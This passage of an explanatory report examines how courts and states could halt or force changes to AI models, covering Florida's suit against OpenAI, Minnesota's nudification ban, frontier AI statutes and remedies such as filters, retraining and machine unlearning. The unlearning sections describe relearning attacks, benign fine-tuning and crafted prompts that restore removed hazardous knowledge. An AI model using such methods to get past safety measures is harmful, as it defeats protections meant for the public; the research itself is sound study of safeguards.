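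Florida also quoted people inside the industry. *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (BeauHD, 2026), a Slashdot post that reproduces Ars Technica's report, lists two documents that support mandatory slowdowns if they become necessary: an OpenAI essay called "An Alien Mind" and a public letter signed by 1,300 people working in AI. It also mentions Paul Christiano, who said when he joined OpenAI's board in September that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Florida concluded that OpenAI's leaders had asked the government "to tie them to the mast," as Ulysses' sailors tied him, and called the company "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man."

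The comparison with Ulysses leaves out that people who want an enforced slowdown generally want it to bind every developer, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made a similar point in reply, saying the company would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it had more safeguards. Florida can use the pause as evidence that the danger is real and that stopping is feasible. OpenAI can use it to argue that there is no emergency, although judges are wary of this argument because a company that stops voluntarily can start again.

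The request to halt development has two further weaknesses. First, a temporary injunction normally protects a court's ability to grant what the plaintiff wants at the end of the case, and the June complaint did not ask for a halt. The complaint concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users in Florida, whereas the new evidence mostly concerns agents breaking into computers elsewhere. Florida could fix this by amending the complaint. Second, the request is vague. Florida's court rules require as much detail in an injunction as the federal rules do, and no official body certifies guardrails for AI models, so the judge would have to choose both the outside party and the standard.

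No ruling on the motion appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### How far a Florida judge's order could reach

An injunction binds a person or company wherever they operate. If the circuit court in Highlands County, Florida, has authority over OpenAI, it can therefore tell the company what to do in California and fine it for refusing. OpenAI could not easily ignore the fines, because by Florida's account it has millions of users in the state.

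However, OpenAI is a Delaware company with its headquarters in San Francisco, so a Florida court can generally hear only claims connected with what the company does in Florida. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this limit in 2017, when it held that California courts could not hear claims against the drugmaker Bristol-Myers Squibb from people who had neither bought nor taken its drug in California. Claims over harm that ChatGPT does to Floridians clearly meet this requirement, but training a model in another state, before anyone in Florida has used it, has a much weaker connection to Florida. Florida's best answer is that OpenAI develops its models for use in ChatGPT, which it sells in Florida.

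The Constitution also restricts a state's power over lawful business elsewhere. In a 1996 case about repainted BMWs, the Supreme Court said that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. But in 2023 the Court upheld a California law that bans in-state sales of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs live outside California. By the same reasoning, Florida could more easily defend an order barring a company from offering a new model to Floridians until an outside party had tested it than an order barring the company from developing the model in San Francisco.

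The narrower order might have nearly the same effect. OpenAI would have to either withhold its newest models from about 23 million people in Florida or have them tested for everyone. Withholding them is feasible because a website can estimate visitors' locations from their internet addresses, though some users would disguise theirs. Excluding only minors would be harder, because OpenAI would need to know each user's age as well as location, and might have to ask adults in Florida for proof of age.

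A ban on use by minors would also face a free speech challenge, since minors have their own right to receive information. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling them violent video games. But in November 2025, the federal appeals court that covers Florida ruled that, while litigation continued, the state could enforce a law that keeps children under 14 off many social media platforms. That law targets platforms with features such as endless scrolling. Florida's motion is broader and would also exclude a 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT to study chemistry.

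### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026, bars website operators and software developers from letting users "nudify" a picture or video, so it targets one ability rather than a whole product. Nudifying a picture or video means altering it to show an intimate body part that the original did not, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to an identifiable individual. Victims can sue, and the state can seek penalties of up to $500,000. Reuters called the law a first-in-the-nation ban (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law*).

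Laws against sexual deepfakes more often punish the person who makes or shares the image. Minnesota legislators heard evidence that this approach can fail. More than half of victims don't know who targeted them, and the images are nearly impossible to remove once they spread, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Three women testified that a man they had all known and trusted had made fake pornographic images of them and dozens of others. Legislators also received an estimate that users of one AI editing tool had made about 3 million sexualized images in its first 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The attorney general's office has since identified the tool as Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

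xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it violates the First Amendment. The statute borrows its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal law on sexual assault, which includes the breast, the buttocks and the inner thigh. Fortune (2026) reports xAI's objection that people routinely show some of these parts in public, and TechSpot gives shirtless men and swimwear as examples. The company also calculated that a business whose users generated 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion.

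Judge Donovan Frank, of the federal court in Minnesota, refused to block the state's AI nudification ban before it took effect and refused again on September 4. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. The company had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank wrote that it would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also took into account that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota (Ticong, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, 2026). Minnesota had argued that a company able to adjust its tool would lose little money. A few days later, Frank also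 declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, granted the suspension that Frank had refused, to last while the appeal goes forward. The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons, according to CBS Minnesota's account in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

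The pause is somewhat surprising because the Eighth Circuit has recently been strict about harm, even in free speech cases. In February it left Minnesota's law on election deepfakes in force, noting that the challengers could probably have finished the case in the year they had spent on their appeal (opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges haven't explained the October order, but it may mean that they took the size of the fines seriously or thought xAI likely to win. By then, the law had changed one feature of Grok in one state for about two months.

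### Whether outputs, code and weights are speech

If the Eighth Circuit reaches the First Amendment question, its answer could affect many of the orders that might remove a model. When the government restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny. The restriction must be the narrowest means of serving a compelling government interest, and most laws fail this test. If a law regulates conduct and limits speech only as a side effect, courts apply an easier test, which the federal TikTok law passed.

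One argument for giving a model's outputs First Amendment protection is that people have a right to receive information. The Supreme Court has also extended protection to video games and the sale of prescription data. Another argument is that developers decide, through training and written policies, what a model will and won't say, which resembles editing. The argument against protection is that nobody intends any particular answer, and the developer often can't predict it. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway was not prepared to treat a chatbot's words as speech. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Barrett questioned whether decisions that a company leaves to an AI system express anyone's views.

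That doubt matters less for images. Someone who asks Grok for a caricature of a politician has a message in mind, much like someone using a paintbrush. Minnesota accepts part of this and argues that any speech rights belong to Grok's users, not to xAI. But courts have often let sellers defend their customers' rights, as when booksellers challenge laws that restrict what people may buy. Minnesota's other main argument is that xAI challenged the whole law, so it must show that the unlawful applications substantially outweigh the lawful ones. xAI does not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing these images.

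Restrictions on protected speech can sometimes survive strict scrutiny. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit applied that test and upheld the conviction of a man who had put a real girl's face on an adult's body in a sexual picture. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's "revenge porn" law under the same test, largely because the law required proof of intent, applied only without the subject's consent and made exceptions for purposes such as reporting crimes. Masnick (2026), in *Judge To xAI*, complains that legislators ignored that law as a model. The nudification law isn't limited to images made without consent, so it could apply to people who edit their own photos. This is probably the most serious objection, because the legislature could easily have added a consent exception. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which had supported an earlier version, said that the final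 bill failed to balance free speech with remedies for victims.

Minnesota is still in a better position than California was when a court blocked much of California's law on election deepfakes. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) noted that the California law restricted political speech, which has the strongest protection, and that intimate images are easier to regulate.

Several federal appeals courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001, the Second Circuit agreed that a program that unlocked DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting the program because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government that wanted open-weight files taken down would rely heavily on this case. Weights also have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since nobody writes them line by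 line or can read them as a set of instructions. Their publishers can answer that researchers study and build on weights as they do with code. No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether weights are protected speech.

Florida's motion may depend more on the reason for the order than on whether a model is speech. In 1931 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances. In 1986 it let New York officials close an adult bookstore as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. An order to keep OpenAI's agents from breaking into other people's computers resembles the bookstore case, while an order that ChatGPT stop saying "I" is much closer to the newspaper case because it would regulate the model's words directly.

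States have difficulty banning an entire service. Montana passed a law in 2023 to ban TikTok from operating in the state, but a federal judge blocked it before it took effect. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment and intruded on the federal government's control of foreign affairs.

### What California and New York can do after a breach

California and New York have the two main state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. Both apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

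| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
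| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Express power to stop deployment | None | None |

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on risky releases in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it and drop the ban.

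An attorney general might still get an injunction under older laws. California's unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, and a New York statute lets the state seek an order against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. A judge would normally order the company to do what it had neglected, such as filing a report, and the model would stay in use.

A developer's duty to follow its published framework could lead to a model's suspension. Several developers have promised in their frameworks not to release a model above a certain level of risk until specific safeguards are in place. Releasing such a model without those safeguards would violate California law, and the attorney general could ask a judge to suspend the model until they were ready. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought such a case. A company that expected one could weaken its framework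 first, since the law requires only that it publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 expressly allows the state attorney general to seek injunctions. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. The law is poorly suited to general-purpose models because it requires intent. Companies also get 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue.

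Delaware and California have obtained a partial check on OpenAI's model releases by agreement. OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed both states not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. It agreed that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. The committee decides when to use that power, but the states can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement.

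### Calls for recalls, and Character.AI's ban on minors

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI, about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked the companies to commit by mid-January to independent audits, warnings to users who had been exposed to harmful answers, and procedures for recalling a model. For a hosted model, a recall could mean going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update, released a few days earlier, that had made the model excessively flattering.

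The letter has no legal force, but ignoring it carries some risk. In Florida, a violation is willful, and therefore subject to penalties, if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A written warning from a state attorney general makes it hard for a company to claim it didn't know.

This kind of pressure may lead a company to withdraw a feature from some users, as Character.AI did. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chatbot conversations for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. It said it would check ages more carefully, and it let minors keep other features, such as making videos and stories with its characters. Families were suing the company, the Texas attorney general was investigating it, the FTC had demanded information, and two senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban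 AI companions for minors. The company cited questions from regulators as a reason for the change. It also had less to lose than OpenAI would, since minors were less than a tenth of its users by its own account.

Character.AI withdrew its main service from minors nationwide, while Florida is seeking a ban only within the state. Even after this change, Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, accusing it of preying on children. A voluntary restriction can weaken a state's case for an injunction, but the state can still seek penalties for earlier conduct and question whether the age checks work.

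### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws, but it has not done so broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach one to the annual defense bill also failed.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The order also called for legislation to preempt state AI laws but told officials not to propose overriding those that protect children. The FTC's July 2026 proposal about companies adjusting their AI's answers to suit state law is part of the same effort.

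The proposals now in Congress differ on preemption of state AI laws. Democrats will control the next House, which makes broad preemption less likely unless it comes with federal rules they consider strong enough.

Existing federal law may also block some state claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. Developers could try to use it as a defense against claims over their models' answers, but the two legislators who wrote it have said it doesn't cover generative AI, because the company's own system helps create the content.

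A new preemption statute would not necessarily end a case like Florida's. The 2025 moratorium exempted laws that apply equally to AI and other products, and laws against deceptive practices and public nuisances apply to every business. If Congress repeated that exemption, the statute could displace the California and New York laws, and perhaps Minnesota's, but leave Uthmeier's request to halt OpenAI's development before the judge in Highlands County.

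## Changing a model instead of withdrawing it

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 by adding a new classifier, and Apple kept its watches on sale by switching off one feature. A judge who finds such a change inadequate can hold the company in contempt. Federal courts developed many of the rules on such changes in two patent disputes over ordinary software, one about Microsoft Word and the other about television recorders.

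### Word without one feature

In 2007 i4i, a small Toronto company, sued Microsoft over how Word handled custom XML, which lets a business create its own tags to label parts of a document, such as the patient's name in a hospital record. A jury found that Word infringed i4i's patent and awarded $200 million. Directions on Microsoft (2009) reported that Judge Leonard Davis raised the sum to $240 million in August 2009 and issued a permanent injunction.

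The injunction i4i won against Microsoft barred it from selling copies of Word that opened files containing custom XML, and from teaching, supporting or advertising that use. Microsoft could still sell Word without the feature, although IPWatchdog's *i4i Victorious at CAFC, Microsoft Word Enjoined Jan. 11, 2010* (2009) described the injunction as an order to stop selling Word. According to Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein's *XML Feature in Microsoft Word Permanently Enjoined in US Patent Case*, the injunction applied only to people who bought or licensed Word after it took effect.

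The main difficulty was the deadline, because Davis had allowed 60 days and Microsoft said removing the feature would take at least five months. The Federal Circuit suspended the order in September and upheld it on December 22, but moved the deadline to January 11, 2010, five months after the original ruling. Microsoft prepared a version without the feature, and Word stayed on sale.

The injunction met the *eBay* test partly because i4i sold a competing product and partly because the feature was a small part of Word. An AI developer in Microsoft's position might have to remove a patented method of editing spreadsheets from its chatbot. Removing it would be easy if the method were in the software around the model, but much harder if the model had learned it in training.

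### Recorders already in people's homes

EchoStar supplied satellite television receivers that could record a program while playing it back. In 2006 a Texas jury found that eight receiver models infringed a TiVo patent and awarded about $74 million. The judge barred EchoStar from making or selling the eight models, or anything "only colorably different" from them. He also ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the receivers customers already had, within 30 days.

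EchoStar disabled none of the receivers and sent them new software instead. The original software had searched the video data for the code that marks the start of each frame, and the new version estimated each frame's position from the average frame rate. EchoStar said that 15 engineers had spent 8,000 hours on the redesign and that a law firm had advised that the new version did not infringe. The judge found EchoStar in contempt of both parts of the order and imposed sanctions of nearly $90 million.

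In *TiVo Inc. v. EchoStar Corp.* (2011), the full Federal Circuit rewrote the test that judges apply to redesigned products.

1. Identify the feature that the patent owner relied on at trial to prove infringement.
2. Compare it with whatever replaced it. If the difference is significant, the new product is "more than colorably different" and the company is not in contempt. The patent owner must bring a new case, even if the new product also infringes.
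3. If the difference is not significant, check whether the new product still infringes. Only then is the company in contempt.

The patent owner has to prove its points by clear and convincing evidence. A change is more likely to count as significant if an engineer in the field would not have found it obvious.

Under this test, the court threw out the contempt finding about continued infringement because the trial judge had not compared the frame-finding feature with its replacement. But it voted seven to five to uphold the finding about the receivers in people's homes. The order required EchoStar to disable recording in eight listed models. EchoStar argued that "Infringing Products" could not include receivers that no longer infringed. The majority answered that a company with doubts about an order must appeal or ask the judge to clarify it. It also said that good faith is no defense to contempt,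 although it can reduce the penalty.

Judge Dyk, writing for the five dissenters, thought the majority had punished EchoStar for violating an unclear order. He also doubted that a judge may forbid a company from replacing infringing software with software that doesn't infringe. His view fits better with the usual policy of encouraging redesigns, but the majority opinion is binding. A few weeks later, EchoStar and its sister company Dish agreed to pay TiVo $500 million.

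The test favors a defendant when the plaintiff has proved its case narrowly. In a 2013 case, the patent owner ARRIS had relied at trial on one identification number in a rival's system (Finnegan, 2013). The rival replaced it with a number that had different components and did a different job, and the Federal Circuit found the difference significant. ARRIS objected that it shouldn't have to prove every possible theory of infringement at trial, but the court replied that the comparison depends on how the patent owner proved its case.

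An order to disable a function in a named product gives the developer less room to fix the function instead of removing it. If a judge ordered a developer to turn off image generation in a particular model, offering even a repaired image generator in that model might violate the order until the judge amended it.

### Filters, substitutes and limits on users

An AI developer has more options than Microsoft had, because it can leave the model alone and change the service around it. The quickest change is usually to add a classifier that blocks forbidden requests. The main drawback is that the classifier also blocks some innocent ones. If one request in a thousand is for something a court has forbidden, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of all other requests will block about ten innocent requests for every forbidden one.

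A classifier that filters outputs suits an order against a particular output, but it would not satisfy an order to destroy weights or to stop using certain training data, because it changes neither. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter has to recognize Spider-Man in order to block him, and has probably learned to do so from pictures of Spider-Man. If a studio won an order to destroy everything derived from its images, that order might cover the filter as well.

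The developer can also send flagged requests to another model, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's classifier blocks something. Users still get an answer, though often a worse one, and the developer has to keep the other model running. This works for an order that concerns an unusually strong capability, such as finding software flaws, because an older model may lack it. It works poorly for an order about encouraging self-harm, because the older model may be more dangerous in that respect.

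Restricting access by age or location would satisfy an order that protects a defined group, such as the ban on minors that Florida has requested. The effect on other users depends on how accurately the developer can identify the group. If a service has 40 million adult users and its age estimates wrongly classify 3% of them as children, 1.2 million adults will have to show identification or lose access. Location is easier to check than age, but it does not establish nationality, so even a perfect location check would not have satisfied the June 2026 letter, which covered foreigners inside the United States.

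### A new name or a new version

Renaming is the cheapest change, and OpenAI has already had to do it. On September 30, 2025, it announced a version of its video generator, Sora, with a feature called "cameo" that let people add their own likeness to AI-made videos. The company Cameo, which had sold personalized videos from celebrities since 2017 and owned the trademark, asked OpenAI to choose another name. OpenAI refused on October 22, and Cameo sued six days later.

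On November 21, Judge Eumi Lee granted a temporary restraining order, 24 days after the suit began. The order was easier to get than it would be in most cases against AI companies, because a trademark plaintiff who is likely to win gets a presumption of irreparable harm. OpenAI argued that it was using "cameo" in its ordinary dictionary sense. Lee answered that dictionaries define a cameo as, for example, a brief appearance by a prominent actor, whereas Sora users could put themselves or their pets in a video. Some of Sora's celebrity greetings were also nearly impossible to tell from Cameo's, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Lee required no bond, since OpenAI had offered no evidence of what the order would cost it.

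OpenAI renamed the feature "Characters," as The American Bazaar reported, and Sora kept generating the same videos. In December Lee extended the restraining order by 45 days (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on 'Cameo' Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025)). On February 14, 2026, she issued a preliminary injunction barring OpenAI from using the name, or anything confusingly similar, for any product, service or feature within Sora (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026)). OpenAI appealed in March but closed Sora that month, which the injunction had not required, and then dropped the appeal (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of 'Cameo' Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026)).

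A new name can satisfy a trademark order or correct a misleading label, but it does not satisfy an order that concerns the model's behavior or training data.

A developer can keep a product's name while replacing the model behind it. ChatGPT has run on many models since 2022, and most users would struggle to say which one answered them. If a court bans one model by name, the developer can connect the product to another, much as Suno did when it retired its old models. Businesses bear most of the burden. An insurer that has tuned its instructions to the old model and tested them on thousands of claims has to repeat the tests, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. If the developer has no adequate replacement, it has to return to an earlier model and lose the improvements made since.

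### Retraining without the disputed data

If an order concerns training data, the most reliable change is to remove that data and train a new model from scratch. For a large model this is very expensive and can take months, and the developer gets no benefit from its earlier training runs.

Changing a model costs less if the disputed data was added late in training. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, and they often fine-tune a finished model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) for particular tasks. A company that wrongly fine-tuned its model on customers' documents could return to the copy it saved before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage without the documents. This would not work for books that were in the training data from the beginning.

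Retraining would probably satisfy an FTC order to delete any model derived from certain data, provided the developer also destroyed the old weights and did not use the old model to generate training examples for the new one. Retraining might not satisfy an order restricting the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator, CommonCanvas, whose developers excluded copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse from its training data. The data still included personal photographs in which he appeared, and the model could draw him.

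Filtering also removes harmless documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that seemed related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the main training documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data. But in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch nearly all hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

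The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. A developer that retrained its model to comply with an order against a capability might therefore also have to restrict the model's web search.

### Removing data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is meant to provide the benefit of retraining without the expense. A developer can't simply find and erase the weights that hold a particular book, because each passage in the training data slightly changes a very large number of weights, and later passages change the same weights again.

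One common method reverses ordinary training, which adjusts the model's weights to make the next word of a text more likely. The developer instead adjusts them to make the next word of the disputed text less likely, while training normally on other material to limit the damage. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal signals when the unwanted topic comes up and tries to leave them unchanged otherwise.

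Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing information from suppressing it. A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain the information behind it. Researchers test for this with a relearning attack, in which they train the altered model a little more and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. If it returns much faster than a model that never had the knowledge could learn it, the information was probably only suppressed.

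Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested 12 unlearning methods on four models. One test used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Three methods barely changed the model. Four badly damaged it, lowering its scores on unrelated subjects as well. The other five lowered its scores on the hazardous topics and left it usable.

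After a fixed amount of retraining, the five usable models regained between 5.9 and 30.2 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions. RMU regained 27.4 points, which, calculating from the paper's figures, appears to be nearly everything it had lost. The researchers also retrained three of the wrecked models, which regained at most 1.2 points. A court that looked only at resistance to relearning might therefore mistake a wrecked model for one whose hazardous knowledge had been successfully removed.

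Shilov and colleagues compared unlearning with removing the material before or during training. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology knowledge. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to match a model with nothing removed.

| Method | When the developer applies it | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | After training | 13 million tokens |
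| Filtering out biology articles | Before training | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | Before training | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to a few parts of the network, then erasing them | During and after training | 92 million tokens |

The last method, which the researchers developed themselves, slowed training on general knowledge by about 6% and worked better than filtering when some biology articles were mislabeled. The models were tiny by commercial standards, so these figures are only a rough guide to larger ones. The method also requires developers to decide before training what they may later have to erase, when few of them know who will sue them.

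O'Brien and colleagues got a similar result with larger models. The ones trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that a developer adds after training.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless text can bring back knowledge that was removed from it, even if the text contains none of the removed material. The paper attributes this largely to similar sentence structure in the harmless text and the removed material. A business that fine-tuned an altered model on its own letters could unknowingly undo the developer's compliance.

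*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, found that unlearning removes knowledge added by fine-tuning much faster than knowledge from the original training. Many tests use invented facts added by fine-tuning, so their results probably overstate how well unlearning would work on a pirated novel in the original training data. Unlearning methods are improving, however. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that most methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal signals, which retraining easily restores. Their method changes weaker patterns and resisted retraining substantially better on three data sets.

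Most users of a hosted model can't retrain it, so unlearning combined with a filter might be enough to satisfy an order about outputs. Some prompts can still defeat these measures. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, cites an experiment that recovered 54% of the supposedly unlearned knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompt, without access to the weights. Unlearning is a weak response to an order to delete a model derived from unlawful data, because the developer would still be using weights that the data helped to produce.

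### When a changed model is the same model

Suppose a court orders a developer to stop offering Model A because it gives users working instructions for breaking into hospital networks. The developer trains Model A for two more weeks on examples of refusing such requests and releases the result as Model B. Nearly all of B's capabilities come from A's training, but the extra training has slightly changed most of the weights. Whether the order covers B depends on its wording.

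| What the order prohibits | Does it cover Model B? | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offering "Model A" | Not literally | The developer might try a new name with no other change |
| Offering a particular file of weights | No | Rounding the numbers would also produce a different file |
| Offering those weights "or any model derived from them" | Yes, even if B is safe | It may cover every later model that learned from A's answers |
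| Offering any model able to give such instructions | It depends on the test | It may cover the developer's unrelated models |
| Giving users such instructions | Only if B gives them | Model A with a good enough filter would comply |

An order against a specific file of weights is precise but easy to avoid, since a developer can produce a slightly different file in minutes. Extending the order to models derived from those weights prevents this, but it also removes the developer's reason to make a modified version safe, because the order would still cover that version after any amount of further training.

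An order against a capability addresses the court's concern, but someone has to measure whether the model still has that capability. B would refuse testers who only asked it for instructions, but testers who could retrain it would probably find the ability intact. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. The order would therefore have to specify the test. A test that includes retraining makes more sense for an open-weight model, whose users can retrain it, than for a hosted one.

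An order barring an output is the easiest kind to comply with and to check, but the model can still produce that output if the filter fails.

*TiVo* suggests how a judge might decide a doubtful case, although its test applies to patent injunctions, and other contempt cases depend on the broader question of whether there is a fair ground of doubt. The judge would ask what the plaintiff proved about Model A. If the plaintiff proved that A gave out the instructions, B's refusals are a significant difference. If a publisher proved that A's weights contained its novels, two weeks of refusal training would change nothing that mattered at trial, so B would count as the same product in that case.

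Statutes do not settle the question either. California's frontier AI law counts the computing used to train the original model as well as any later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version would not fall outside the law just because the fine-tuning took little computing. The law requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" version of a model but doesn't define the phrase.

An agency that can act quickly has less need to word its orders carefully. The June letter named two Anthropic models, so its literal terms would not have covered a retrained version under another name, but the Commerce Department could have sent a second letter the same day. A private plaintiff would have to return to court. After *TiVo*, a developer unsure whether an injunction covers Model B would do well to show the model to the judge before releasing it.

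### Copies that other people hold

Even if the court accepts Model B, others may still have copies of Model A, such as a cloud partner that holds the weights in several data centers. The developer has to supply the new version and make sure the partner deletes or disables the old one. Their contract will probably allow for this, and an injunction can bind the partner too.

Most business customers don't have a copy of the model's weights. A bank that has paid to fine-tune a hosted model, for example, usually relies on the developer's servers to run both the original model and the bank's changes to it, so its version stops working when the original does. The developer may be able to repeat the fine-tuning on a replacement model, but the bank will need to test the result.

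Some customers run the weights on their own closed networks. Anthropic had no access to the copies of Claude it delivered to the Pentagon, so it could not have replaced them without the Pentagon's help. Other businesses have distilled their own small models from a larger one. The wording of an order on derived models would include these too, but the businesses are not parties to the case, and the developer may not know the small models exist.

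Downloaded copies are the hardest for the developer to change, because they lack the connection that let Tesla update its cars and EchoStar update its receivers. The developer can post Model B and urge people to switch, but those who want Model A's abilities have the least reason to switch. They could also download Model B and retrain it until the abilities came back.

A company that can't comply with an order has a defense to civil contempt, so a judge probably could not punish the developer for copies beyond its control. The judge could still order it to take down its own download page, ask other websites to remove the file, and notify any license holders it can identify.
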